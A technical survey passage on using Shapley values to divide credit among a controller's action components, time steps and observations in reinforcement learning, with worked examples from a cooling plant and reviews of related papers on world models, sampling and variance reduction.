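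*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes a method in which the policy chooses every later action. A model learns which state variables and action components affect each part of the next state, and the method uses it to trace a chain of effects from an action to a reward. It simulates only the most likely course of events. A Shapley payoff needs the average over many courses, because the most likely one would leave out, for example, a one-in-ten chance of overheating. The method also gives the action a single weight for its influence on each variable, so it does not divide the credit among components.

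It helps to use the same random draws for every coalition. Otherwise, the rollout with the fan on might have a hot afternoon and the rollout with the fan off a cool one, and the difference in payoff would partly reflect the weather.

### The average afternoon and the actual one

Rollouts give a payoff averaged over all the disturbances the model can generate, but an engineer who asks what the pump did on a particular afternoon wants to compare coalitions under the disturbances that occurred then. If clouds came over at two o'clock, every coalition should be evaluated under the same clouds. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on recorded transitions can't provide this comparison without further assumptions.

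*WhatIf* (2026) shows why with an example. Suppose a hidden disturbance $U$, as likely to be positive as negative, changes the state by $U$ under one action. Under another action, it might also change the state by $U$, or it might change it by $-U$. The records look the same in both cases, because the plant takes only one action at a time and each action produces the same distribution of outcomes. Yet switching from the first action to the second would make no difference in the first case and a difference of $-2U$ in the second.

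Both papers avoid this problem by starting from the recorded outcome and adding the model's predicted difference between the two actions. This correction has no effect on a Shapley division of the next state, because it shifts every coalition's payoff by the same amount and the shift cancels when payoffs are subtracted.

The correction can matter when the payoff has a threshold. Suppose a server must stay below 30 °C, and the model predicts 27 °C with the fan on and 29 °C with it idle. Both predictions are below the limit, so the fan gets no credit for safety. If the recorded temperature with the fan on was 29 °C, the corrected prediction for an idle fan is 31 °C, so the fan gets credit for preventing a violation.

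Carelessly mixing recorded outcomes with model predictions can make the shares reflect luck. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, where the players are whole actions, Li and colleagues reuse the recorded outcomes for as long as a rollout repeats the recorded states and actions, and draw new outcomes once it departs from them. In a component attribution, only the full coalition repeats the recorded action. Suppose that good weather raised that day's savings from the expected \$21 to \$25. Using 25 for the full coalition and averages for the other seven would add 4/3 to each component's share, raising the valve's from 1 to 2.33. Li and colleagues average each action's credit over many runs, so good and bad luck cancel, but an explanation of one afternoon can't rely on such averaging. The analyst should either score the full coalition with the model too, or hold the same disturbances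 fixed for all eight coalitions.

A model that starts from what happened may also be easier to learn. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) found this in settings where it is harder to predict how the environment changes on its own than how an action changes it. A cooling plant could well be such a setting, since the weather and the computing load are harder to forecast than the effect of a faster pump.

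### Controllers that plan with the model

Some controllers choose actions by planning with a world model instead of getting them directly from a policy network. They simulate many action sequences, carry out the beginning of the best one, and then plan again. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee et al., 2026) uses such a planner for a simulated cube-moving task. Each plan covers 25 steps and requires simulating 9,000 candidate sequences, 300 in each of 30 rounds.

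For a controller that plans by search, "let the policy choose the next action" means rerunning the whole search inside the rollout whenever a new plan is due. Changing the first action and keeping the rest of the plan takes less computation. This gives the score the planner would have given the mixed action, so it explains the planner's choice. But it underestimates the controller's ability to recover, because the real controller would replan after something went wrong.

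If the planner's search is thorough and includes every mixture, no mixture can have a higher predicted payoff than the chosen action, since the planner would have picked it instead. The total to divide is then never negative, but a single component's share can be. Suppose opening a valve alone loses 10, running a pump alone changes nothing, and doing both gains 1. The valve's share is (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5 and the pump's is (0 + 11)/2 = 5.5.

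Like an actor trained against a critic, a planner tends to pick actions that its model overrates. The cube planner failed at 23 of the 30 tasks that Li and colleagues gave it, and the model had predicted success in 21 of those 23. In those 21 cases, an attribution computed with the same model would have explained the predicted success instead of the actual failure. Yu and colleagues train a policy on rollouts from the same model they later use for explanations. They regard this as an advantage because it keeps the explanation closer to the agent's intention. That is reasonable for explaining why the controller chose an action. To find out what the action achieved, an analyst needs a simulator, or at least a model that the controller didn't use.

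### An exact answer for linear models

If the model and the policy are both linear, the analyst needs no rollouts. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization in Dynamic Bayesian Network Hybrid Models of Biomanufacturing Processes*, derive a formula for the shares in the course of designing a controller for fermentation. A dynamic Bayesian network is a diagram of variables at successive times, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability rule for each variable. Theirs predicts the next state from deviations:

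$$s_{t+1} = \mu^s_{t+1} + (\beta^s_t)^\top (s_t - \mu^s_t) + (\beta^a_t)^\top (a_t - \mu^a_t) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu^s$ and $\mu^a$ are the average states and actions, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^a$ hold the effects of the state variables and action components on the next state. The policy is $a_t = \mu^a_t + \vartheta_t^\top (s_t - \mu^s_t)$, so the controller reacts in proportion to each state variable's deviation from its average.

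A deviation in the state therefore reaches the next step by two routes, directly and through the controller's reaction. Together they multiply it by $(\beta^s_t)^\top + (\beta^a_t)^\top \vartheta_t^\top$. Let $R_{h+1,t}$ be the product of these matrices from step $h+1$ to step $t$, or the identity matrix if $h = t$. The players are all the state variables and action components at step $h$, absent players sit at their averages, and the payoff is the expected state at step $t+1$. The shares are

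$$\phi(s_h^k) = R_{h+1,t}\,(\beta^s_h)^\top e_k\,(s_h^k - \mu_h^{s,k}), \qquad \phi(a_h^k) = R_{h+1,t}\,(\beta^a_h)^\top e_k\,(a_h^k - \mu_h^{a,k}),$$

where $e_k$ is a column of zeros with a 1 in place $k$. The formula is this short because each player adds the same amount to every coalition, as with an additive critic.

In the paper's main text, the theorem has $\beta^s$ in both lines, but this is a misprint in the action line, which should have $\beta^a$, as in the appendix proof. With five state variables and one action component, the transpose of $\beta^s$ has five columns and can't multiply a vector with one entry, while the transpose of $\beta^a$ has one column and can. The shares sum to the predicted state minus its average, not to the predicted state itself, as the main text has it.

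A small case shows the formula at work. Let $s$ be a temperature's deviation from its average, with two action components, also measured from their averages:

$$s' = 0.9s + 0.5a_1 - 0.2a_2.$$

If $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, the first component contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 degrees to the next state and the second contributes −0.2 × 1 = −0.2. If the policy then sets $a_1 = -0.4s$ and $a_2 = 0$, the following step multiplies each contribution by 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

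| | Next step | One step later, policy reacts | One step later, no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second component | −0.2 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The contributions shrink by a factor of 0.7 at each step, so a payoff that covers the whole future stays finite. If every degree costs a dollar at each step and $\gamma = 0.9$, then, counting from the next step, the first component costs $1/(1 - 0.63) \approx 2.70$ dollars and the second saves 0.54 dollars.

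Zheng and colleagues applied their formula to a yeast that makes citrate from oil. The state consists of cell mass, citrate, oil, nitrogen and volume, and the only action component is the oil feed rate. For two batches, they divided the predicted final citrate concentration among the inputs at 60 hours of a 140-hour run. In the first batch, the model predicted 109.83 grams per litre. Plentiful oil and nitrogen raised the prediction, and a high cell mass lowered it slightly. In the second batch, a shortage of oil lowered the prediction by 0.96 grams per litre, while cell mass and nitrogen raised it by 0.12 and 0.08. Scientists confirmed that the second batch had received little oil and had produced little citrate.

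The feed rate was a player in these calculations, but the paper gives figures only for the state variables. The action had only one component, so there was also no credit to divide among action components. The scientists' comment is a sanity check on the state variables and doesn't test the action line of the formula.

A linear model also cannot represent interactions between components. Adding a term $0.3a_1a_2$ to the small case would add 0.6 degrees when both components are present, and each would get half. The shares would be 1.3 and 0.1, so the second component would go from cooling to warming. Zheng and colleagues justify a linear model for plants with fast sensors, such as a sensor that reads every six minutes in a process that changes over hours. But their own case study uses four-hour steps, and in the equations behind their simulator, cell growth depends on oil multiplied by nitrogen,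 so the linear model probably misses some interactions.

For nonlinear models, *Sensitivity Analysis on Policy-Augmented Graphical Hybrid Models with Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhao, Xie and Luo, 2024) returns to simulation. The method samples a plausible model and an order of the players, then adds the players one by one, running the process forward under the policy each time. Each run gives the state at every later step, so the same runs can be used to divide credit for the result at ten hours and at a hundred. The players are random disturbances, model coefficients and the policy's own coefficients, with absent policy coefficients set to zero. Dividing credit among policy coefficients shows which of the controller's reactions mattered, such as its reaction to low nitrogen, but not which of its outputs mattered at a particular time, such as noon.

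### Errors in the model

Like a critic, a world model must extrapolate to combinations of settings missing from its training data. If the fan and pump always ran together in that data, half of the cooling plant's coalitions would be missing, because they have one on and the other off.

A model can also predict recorded data well while reacting too weakly to actions. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports that one model's predictions changed far more when the researchers altered the state than when they replaced the action. Part of this difference may be correct, since a single action often changes little. But if a model reacts to actions half as strongly as it should, and the payoff is linear in its predictions, every component's Shapley value will be half what it should be.

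Errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. In four training runs in the same paper, the mean squared error averaged about 0.07 after one step, 0.57 after five and 1.12 after ten. In the small case, if the model learns 0.95 instead of 0.9 as the effect of $s$ on $s'$, each step multiplies contributions by 0.75 instead of 0.7. After ten steps, the predicted contributions are about twice the true ones, although both are tiny by then because the controller keeps correcting the temperature. The error would matter much more in a plant where small deviations grow. Shorter rollouts accumulate less error but depend more on the estimated value of the last state.

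The $2e$ bound on the error in each share still holds, with $e$ now the largest error in any coalition's predicted return.

One way to handle model error is to use several plausible models. Zheng and colleagues fitted a network with 985 coefficients to as few as eight production runs, so many different sets of coefficients agree with the data. They average the Shapley values over a probability distribution of these sets. Yu and colleagues train five models for a similar reason. Averaging the Shapley values is safer than computing them once from average coefficients. If a deviation is multiplied by 0.5 at each step in one model and by 0.9 in another, the average fraction left after two steps is (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53, but the average coefficient of 0.7 gives 0.7² = 0.49.

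The evidence that averaging helps is about how well the controller performs. With eight production runs, Zheng and colleagues' controller earned a reward of 103 when its training allowed for uncertainty about the model, and 95 when it didn't. With fifteen runs the rewards were 120 and 118, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody seems to have tested whether averaging makes the shares more accurate.

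As with random replacements, the results should include the spread across models as well as the average. If one model gives the second component −0.2 and another gives it +0.1, the average is −0.05, but the sign of its share is unknown. Each model should score all the coalitions, because if one model scores the coalitions that include the pump and another scores the rest, the difference between the models becomes part of the pump's share.

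### Finding the predictions that went wrong

When a plant performs worse than a world model predicted, it helps to know which predictions were responsible. Li and colleagues address this problem in a November 2026 study of the transfer gap, the difference between a controller's return in the real environment and the return the world model predicts for it. The players are time steps, and a coalition is a set of steps at which the world model's prediction replaces what really happened.

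Each rollout follows the recorded run until it reaches a step in the coalition, where the model predicts the next state and reward. If the predicted state differs from the recorded one, the model and the policy generate the rest of the rollout. With no steps in the coalition the result is the real return, and with all of them it is the model's return, so the Shapley values add up to the difference between the two. The method needs one recorded run, the policy, and a model that can start from any recorded state, but it doesn't require resetting the real plant.

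A run of 1,860 steps has too many coalitions to try, so Li and colleagues treat each half of the run as one player, discard any part with a negligible share, and keep halving what remains. Eleven rounds are enough to reach single steps. This works if only a few steps matter and their errors push the return in the same direction. Two opposite errors in the same half could cancel, and the method would then discard both.

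In the first experiments, the original simulator served as the world model and an altered copy served as the real world. In the video game Pong, the controller's screen went black at 15 steps, and its score fell from 21 to 15. The method attributed the drop to two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311. The first led to a lost point only at step 600. In tests on Pong runs of 100 to 3,000 steps, the method needed 28 to 156 rollouts, and removing the top-ranked blackouts always restored the full score. The same Shapley calculation without the halving needed about 750 rollouts at 100 steps and 4,200 at 300, and mostly failed on longer runs.

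The perfect result on Pong is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues removed blackouts in the order their own method ranked them until the score recovered, then gave the other methods the same number of removals. The result is more persuasive because removing only one or two of the 10 or 20 blackouts was enough. A test in a small grid world avoids the problem, because the researchers themselves subtracted a penalty at one, two or five steps. The method found exactly those steps, even in a run of a million steps.

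The last experiments used two learned world models. One of them, DIAMOND, generates the frames of Pong. It overestimated the payoff more as its predictions got longer.

| Steps predicted | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess in predicted score | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 23.9 |

The other model, LeWM, is the one the cube planner uses. Nobody knows the true causes of a learned model's errors, so Li and colleagues tested the rankings by inserting real transitions at the top-ranked steps and counting how many it took for the model to predict the real outcome. In one Pong run, DIAMOND predicted that the ball would pass the opponent at step 66, and inserting the real transition at step 61 was enough to correct the score. The table gives the average number of insertions. For the cube, each insertion covered one of ten five-step blocks.

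| How the steps were ranked | Pong, 14 runs | Cube, 45 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, same direction as the gap first | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Shapley value, by size | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Error in the predicted image | 6.0 | – |
| Error in the model's internal representation | 7.3 | 6.4 |

On each task, one of the two Shapley rankings beats the simple error measures, but it is a different one each time, so an analyst wouldn't know in advance which to use. Li and colleagues recommend trying both. On Pong, the better ranking needed fewer insertions than the image error in nine runs and more in three, a difference that could be due to chance. On the cube, 27 of the 45 runs needed at least half of the blocks, so the errors were not confined to a few steps.

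The method could help an analyst who doubts a component attribution. Suppose the model predicted savings of \$21 for the noon action, but the plant saved \$18. The method might trace the \$3 difference to the model's prediction for two o'clock. The analyst could then examine that error, collect more data on similar moments, or end the rollouts before that step.

But a recorded run exists only for the action the controller took, so the method checks only one of the eight coalitions. The \$3 gap could come from a missed heat wave that affected all eight payoffs equally, in which case the shares would still be right. It could also come from overestimating the payoff of using the fan and pump together, which would make the shares wrong.

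The analyst also needs real or simulated runs of some of the mixed actions to tell these cases apart. With runs for all eight coalitions, she could divide each coalition's gap among the time steps, then divide each step's part among the fan, pump and valve. Because Shapley values are linear, the results would show how much each faulty prediction had added to each component's share. Li and colleagues did not try this, and it would take a lot of computation, since dividing a single 100-step Pong run among its time steps took 4,371 rollouts on average.

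## From one decision to a whole episode: time and computing cost

The attributions so far replace a component's setting for one step and then let the controller resume. This works for a question about the noon decision. An engineer who wants to know whether the plant needs its pump at all has to keep the pump idle for more than one step. If she also wants to know when during the day the pump mattered, she has to divide the result among time steps as well as components. Both changes affect the shares, and dividing among time steps can require a lot of computation.

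### One step, a window or the whole episode

Let $W$ be the set of time steps at which absent components receive replacement values. At each of these steps the controller computes its full action from the current state, but the plant receives the controller's settings only for the components in $C$. At all other steps the plant receives the full action. The payoff is

$$v_W(C) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \ \Big|\ \text{components outside } C \text{ replaced at every } t \in W\Big].$$

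If $W$ contains only the first step, this is the payoff from measured return used earlier. With a longer $W$, the controller keeps adjusting the components that are present, partly to make up for the absent ones, so a present component no longer has one fixed setting. The player is then the pump as the controller operates it throughout $W$, rather than the pump's setting at noon.

Suppose a tank's water warms by 0.2 °C per step while its pump idles. At half speed the pump holds the temperature steady, and at full speed it cools the water by 0.2 °C per step. The controller uses half speed at the target temperature and full speed above it. Each degree above the target costs a dollar per step, and no other component affects the tank, so the pump's share is the cost it avoids. An episode lasts 50 steps.

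| Pump idles for | Controller's later settings | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The first step | React to the warmer water | \$0.20 |
| The first step | Frozen at half speed | \$10 |
| The first ten steps | React to the warmer water | \$20 |
| All 50 steps | None reach the pump | \$255 |

The pump looks almost worthless over a single step, because the controller repairs the damage one step later, but it is essential over the whole episode. The one-step costs of all 50 steps add up to only \$10, since each is calculated with the pump working the rest of the time. The one-step figure is right for judging a particular setting, and the ten-step figure for an outage that lasts until a technician arrives.

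Losing a component for one step can lower the payoff more than losing it for the whole episode. If a drone in flight loses a rotor for one step, it may crash. If the rotor is dead from the start, the drone may never leave the ground, and a payoff that counts only crash damage then shows no loss.

The gap between \$0.20 and \$10 comes from the controller's reaction. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this kind of reaction from the physical effect of an action. In its simulated example, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's choice at step 10, the estimated chance of success would have been 0.82. Changing only the later decisions, to what they would have been after the override, gives 0.374. Changing the treatment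 at step 10 as well adds the remaining 0.446, which the paper attributes to the patient's state.

They then use Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. In a cooling plant, the same step could show how much of the recovery from an idle pump came through the fan's later settings. The first split is less neutral because it makes two changes in only one order. Changing the treatment first and the later decisions second can give a different split.

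### Counting the players

With a critic, exact Shapley values for one decision take very little computation. Two components need 4 evaluations and eight need 256, which a neural network can process in one batch. But a critic that scores a single action can't evaluate replacing components over a window of steps, so that requires rollouts. The table shows how the choice of players affects the number of payoffs for eight components and 50 steps.

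| Players | Number of players | Payoffs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Components at one step | 8 | 256 |
| Components at each step, with a separate game per step | 8 in each of 50 games | 12,800 |
| Components over the whole episode | 8 | 256 |
| Components in each of five ten-step windows | 40 | About 1.1 trillion |
| Components at each step, in one joint game | 400 | About 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

The 50 separate games are feasible to compute, but their totals don't add up to the gain relative to an episode spent entirely at replacement values. The 400-player game does divide that gain. It also captures interactions across time, such as a pump setting at noon that helps only if the fan speeds up at one o'clock, but it has too many coalitions for any computer to enumerate.

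Work on forecasting models uses the same layout with inputs as players. *TempShap* (2026) treats each feature at each past time step as a player, estimates the shares, and averages their absolute values into profiles over time. The profiles are easy to read, but they omit the signs, so an engineer could no longer tell a helpful pump setting from a harmful one.

Grouping reduces the number of players. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups variables over stretches of time, and *TimeSHAP* (2020) merges older, unimportant events into one player. For a controller, natural groups would be the pump during start-up or the fans during the afternoon peak.

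Grouping can change the shares, however. Suppose a job earns a reward of 6 only if the fan runs all day and the pump runs both morning and afternoon. If the pump's morning and afternoon are separate players, each of the three players gets 2, so the pump gets 4 in total. If the pump's whole day is one player, the pump and fan get 3 each. Splitting only the pump's day therefore raises its credit from 3 to 4, although nothing in the plant has changed. In this example, splitting the fan's day in the same way makes the shares equal again.

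Replacing one player at a time takes less computation. Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* to find which part of a system caused a fault, and when. They ignore interactions mainly to save computation, but also argue that several root causes are unlikely to occur at exactly the same time. That is reasonable for rare faults, but a controller's components act together at every step, so this shortcut would bring back the errors of one-at-a-time tests, such as giving zero credit to each of six interchangeable fans.

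### Sampling joining orders

When there are too many coalitions to enumerate, an analyst can sample the orders in which players join. For each of $k$ random orders, she starts with no players present, adds them one by one, and records how much each addition changes the payoff. She then averages each player's changes across the $k$ orders. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes this as the classical sampling method.

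Each joining order of $n$ players takes $n + 1$ rollouts and gives every player one marginal contribution. The contributions in each order add up exactly to the total, so the estimated shares do too. Heuillet and colleagues draw separate coalitions for each agent, which takes $2Mn$ rollouts for $M$ samples per agent. For eight players and 400 samples each, joining orders take 3,600 rollouts and separate draws take 6,400. With only eight players, running each of the 256 coalitions 14 times takes about as many rollouts as the joining orders and removes the error from sampling orders.

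The standard error measures how far the average is likely to be from the true share. If a player's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of $d$, then

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With a standard deviation of 20 and 400 independent samples, the standard error is 20/√400 = 1. An estimated share of 3 then has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5. Halving the error takes 1,600 samples. In the 400-player game, 400 orders require 160,400 rollouts, or about 8 million simulated steps.

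This interval relies on an approximation that is exact only as the number of samples grows without limit, as *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) points out. A Hoeffding bound holds for any number of samples, provided that the contributions lie in a known range of length $L$:

$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\,e^{-2k\varepsilon^2/L^2}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of players. If contributions span a range of 100, keeping the error below 2 with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 orders, compared with about 400 under the approximation. Keeping it below 2 for all 400 players at once, with the same confidence, takes about 12,100.

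The extra caution matters when a component is rarely decisive. Suppose a valve setting adds \$1,000 in one of every thousand orders and nothing in the rest, so its share is \$1. A random sample of 400 orders has a 67% chance of missing all the orders where the setting matters. If it does, the analyst would report a share of zero with a standard error of zero.

### Shared random seeds

Part of the variation in a marginal contribution comes from the joining order, and part comes from random events such as weather. If the two rollouts being compared have returns with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, random events give their difference a variance of

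$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Independent rollouts have $\rho = 0$. Giving both rollouts the same random events raises $\rho$ and reduces the variance. Suppose the variance of 400 in the earlier example consists of 100 from the order and 300 from random events. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 300 falls to 30 and the total to 130. The standard deviation then drops from 20 to 11.4, and the standard error from 1 to 0.57, with no extra rollouts.

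Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect of pairing runs by seed in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. Across three policy objectives and two outcomes, the correlation between runs with the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one objective, the estimated range for the policy's effect on an index of wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with paired runs, and −0.097 to 0.018 when the same number of runs were treated as independent. The seeds also controlled training, so the correlations may differ for a controller that is already trained. Sharma notes that pairing makes the estimate worse if the correlation is negative.

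Using the same seed doesn't always give every coalition the same random events. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, so if one rollout uses an extra number, every later event receives a different draw. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random states for the agent and the environment. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, goes further and ties each draw to a named event. In the cooling plant, the cloud cover at two o'clock would then be the same in every coalition, even if restarting an idle pump had used some random numbers.

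Pairing also helps less once the rollouts diverge. *DC-Ada* (2026), which compares runs of robot teams, predicts a gain when a change is small and the paths remain similar. If a robot falls in one rollout and keeps walking in the other, the two have little in common, even on the same ground. The standard error must also reflect how the analyst drew the events. If all 400 orders share one simulated afternoon, the standard error describes the uncertainty for that afternoon only.

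### Local values from restarted rollouts

Heuillet and colleagues argue that Shapley values can't explain a single episode or action, because individual episodes aren't comparable. In *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024) respond by making the rollouts comparable. Their method resets the environment to the state of interest, draws a coalition that excludes the agent being evaluated, and runs the episode to its end. It then adds the agent and reruns the episode from the same state and seed. The difference between the two runs, averaged over several coalitions, is the agent's local value in that state.

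The test used three predators chasing one prey in a world without randomness, where eight rollouts give the exact values. Over 1,000 episodes, the rollout estimates matched the direction of the exact values better than the shares a network had learned during training, and they improved with more samples. The learned shares were barely better than random numbers. This comparison somewhat favours the rollouts, because the network had learned discounted returns and the exact values were undiscounted.

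In one chase, a predator's value stayed close to zero from the fifth step on, which wasn't obvious from its path. Just before the catch, the values of the other two also fell sharply, since either could finish the chase or the prey might run into one of them. In a second task, with three mobile-phone antennas, all values declined over the 20 steps because less time remained to earn rewards. A pump's share could fall late in an episode for the same reason.

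These results address only part of the objection. An absent agent does nothing from the chosen state until the end of the episode, so the local value measures its contribution from that moment on, not the effect of its next action. With components as players, idle settings would replace inactive agents. To explain a single action, an analyst would keep the reset and the shared seed but use the idle setting for one step only. Heuillet and colleagues also mention the contribution of one episode to training, which rollouts of a finished policy don't measure.

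The replay also requires full control of the environment. A saved state must include everything that affects the future, such as temperatures inside the pipes, timers and any memory in the controller. Sensor readings alone may not be enough. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using a learned model when no simulator is available, but leave testing one to future work.

### Credit for the steps of a recorded run

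*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by Li and colleagues, treats the whole action at each time step as one player. It reduces computation by using every simulated coalition to estimate every player's share. To do this, it rewrites the Shapley formula so that each coalition's payoff counts positively for its members and negatively for the other players. In the three-component cooling plant, for example, the payoff of 20 for the fan and pump together would have weight 1/6 in each of their shares and −1/3 in the valve's. The method samples mostly very small and very large coalitions, which have the largest weights.

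The same rewriting would work for 400 component-and-step players, and one rollout would then update all 400 shares instead of just one. But each update uses a whole payoff instead of a small difference between neighbouring coalitions, so it can be much noisier, and the estimated shares add up to the right total only on average.

Li and colleagues tested the credits mainly by training with them. In one task of 100 steps, only the first action affected the final reward, and every reward included heavy noise. Their method learned the task in all runs, while two standard methods learned it in about 58% and 5% of runs. It used twice as many simulated steps per episode, because it ran one counterfactual rollout for each real one.

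In another task, which required up to 25 correct actions in a row, the method did worse as the sequence grew because most random coalitions broke the sequence and earned no reward. A walking robot would have the same problem. With half of its 400 settings replaced at random, it would almost always fall, so most rollouts would provide little information about individual torques.

Li and colleagues' reuse of recorded outcomes would also have to change, because a rollout with continuous temperatures almost never returns to a recorded state. Component attribution would instead need rollouts that share the same disturbances. Their method requires a simulator that can be reset, and they leave tests on simulated robots to future work.

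He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, a short paper at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, avoid the simulator. Their players are the state-action pairs of a recorded run, and the payoff is the expected return given the pairs in the coalition:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\ \Big|\ C\Big].$$

Because the data contain no rewards, a learned score for how much an action resembles an expert's replaces $r_t$. The conditional Shapley ranking was tested by altering its top-ranked actions in the data and training new policies. In all six comparisons on simulated robots, performance fell further than with an ordinary Shapley ranking. A simpler ranking by advantage came within about three points of the conditional ranking every time and once produced a slightly larger drop.

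If each player is one component at one step, the same formula could use an ordinary plant log. But it would measure how much each setting helps predict the return, which may differ from the setting's effect on the return. As with matching draws, a useless valve could get credit because it opens whenever the fan speeds up.

### Learning to predict the shares

Sampling must be repeated for every new decision. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to output the Shapley values for any state. Their method, FastSVERL, treats observations as players. One network learns the payoffs of coalitions, and a second learns shares whose sums match those payoffs as closely as possible.

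To explain returns, FastSVERL hides observations only when the controller is in the state under study and uses the original policy everywhere else. This is close to replacing an action component for one step, except that the observations are hidden again if the controller comes back to that state.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight observations and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the payoffs and the shares, though errors in the payoff network made the shares less accurate. They then trained it on games with 24 to 36 observations, the largest with at least 280 billion states. The second network converged after 0.7 to 0.8 million updates in each game, so the number of updates barely grew with the game's size. The accuracy of the shares in these larger games couldn't be checked because exact values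 couldn't feasibly be computed.

For action components, the second network would take the state, the action and the replacement action, and learn shares $\hat\phi_i$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_C\Big[\Big(Q(s, a_C, a'_{\bar C}) - Q(s,a') - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i\Big)^2\Big],$$

with coalitions drawn according to the Shapley weights. The critic already supplies the payoffs, so the first network is unnecessary. With eight components, 256 critic evaluations are so cheap that a learned approximation gains little. It could be worthwhile for a robot with 38 actuators and a critic that allows interactions, or for explaining every decision in a long log.

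Beechey and Şimşek also replaced the payoff network with a single random sample per coalition, because a network trained on squared error learns the average of noisy targets. This halved the total training and matched the accuracy of training on exact payoffs. When payoffs come from rollouts, an analyst could similarly train on one rollout per coalition instead of averaging hundreds. Beechey and Şimşek tested only controllers that choose from a list of actions, so the method's accuracy for continuous torques or pump speeds is unknown.

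A final correction makes the predicted shares add up to the true total by dividing any shortfall equally among the components. If the network predicts 6.4, 2.9 and 0.8 for the fan, pump and valve, and the true total is 11, each gets another 0.3. A component with no effect, correctly predicted at zero, would get the same addition as the others. An analyst should therefore check a few decisions against exact shares, because the correction guarantees the right total even when the individual shares are wrong.

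## Which observations moved each action component

Component attribution can show that the pump was worth \$3 at noon, but it can't explain why the controller set the pump to 0.4. To explain the setting, an analyst treats the controller's observations as the players and the pump's setting as the payoff. Each observation's share is then in units of pump setting, not dollars.

A controller whose action has three components needs three such games. The players are the same in each game, but the payoff is a different component of the action. The results form a table with a row for each observation and a column for each component. For a simulated four-legged robot with 27 observations and eight torques, the table has 216 entries for a single moment.

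Most work that uses Shapley values to explain a single controller attributes its actions to its observations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to apply SHAP, a popular family of Shapley approximations for machine learning, to every state in one or more episodes to find how each input affects the policy.

### The expected action as a payoff

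Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Its "continuous policy game" applies to policies that draw each action from a bell curve of fixed width. The centre of the curve, $\mu(s)$, is the expected action in state $s$. The payoff of a coalition $C$ of observations is the expected action when only those observations are known:

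$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\mu(s').$$

Here $s_C$ holds the current values of the known observations, and $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that the controller is in state $s'$ given those values. The analyst averages the controller's settings over all the moments in normal operation when the known observations had the same values as now.

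The payoff is $\mu(s)$ when every observation is known and the controller's long-run average action when none is known. If the pump is at 0.40 and its average is 0.25, the observations' shares add up to the difference, 0.15.

In this definition, $\mu$ is a single number. A natural extension to a controller with several outputs uses $\mu_i$, the expected setting of component $i$, with one game per component. The method also works for a deterministic policy, because such a policy generally takes different actions for different observations.

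The conditional average is closer to the original policy in mean squared error than any other rule that uses only the known observations. It also avoids the problems with two other ways to handle missing observations that Beechey and colleagues considered. One is to train a new policy for every subset of observations, but training may fail when the subset contains too little information, and the new policy may behave quite differently from the original. The other is to give the controller a special value that means "unknown", but if that value never appeared in training, the controller has not learned to treat it that way.

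It is hard to compute, though. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions, because exact temperatures and velocities rarely recur and the averages would have to be estimated. FastSVERL, by Beechey and Şimşek, estimates such averages, but only for controllers that choose from a list of actions.

### Conditional and marginal replacement

The formula above uses conditional replacement, which fills in missing observations with values that fit the known ones, as the matching draws do for action components. Marginal replacement fills them in regardless of the known values.

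Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the next shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car turns right at the first sign with probability 1, compared with an average of 0.5 over both signs. Conditional replacement attributes 0.25 each to the arrow and the distance, because either one identifies the sign. If the car uses only the arrow, marginal replacement attributes 0.5 to the arrow and nothing to the distance. But this requires evaluating the car's behavior at a sign with a right arrow and a distance of 2 miles, which doesn't exist.

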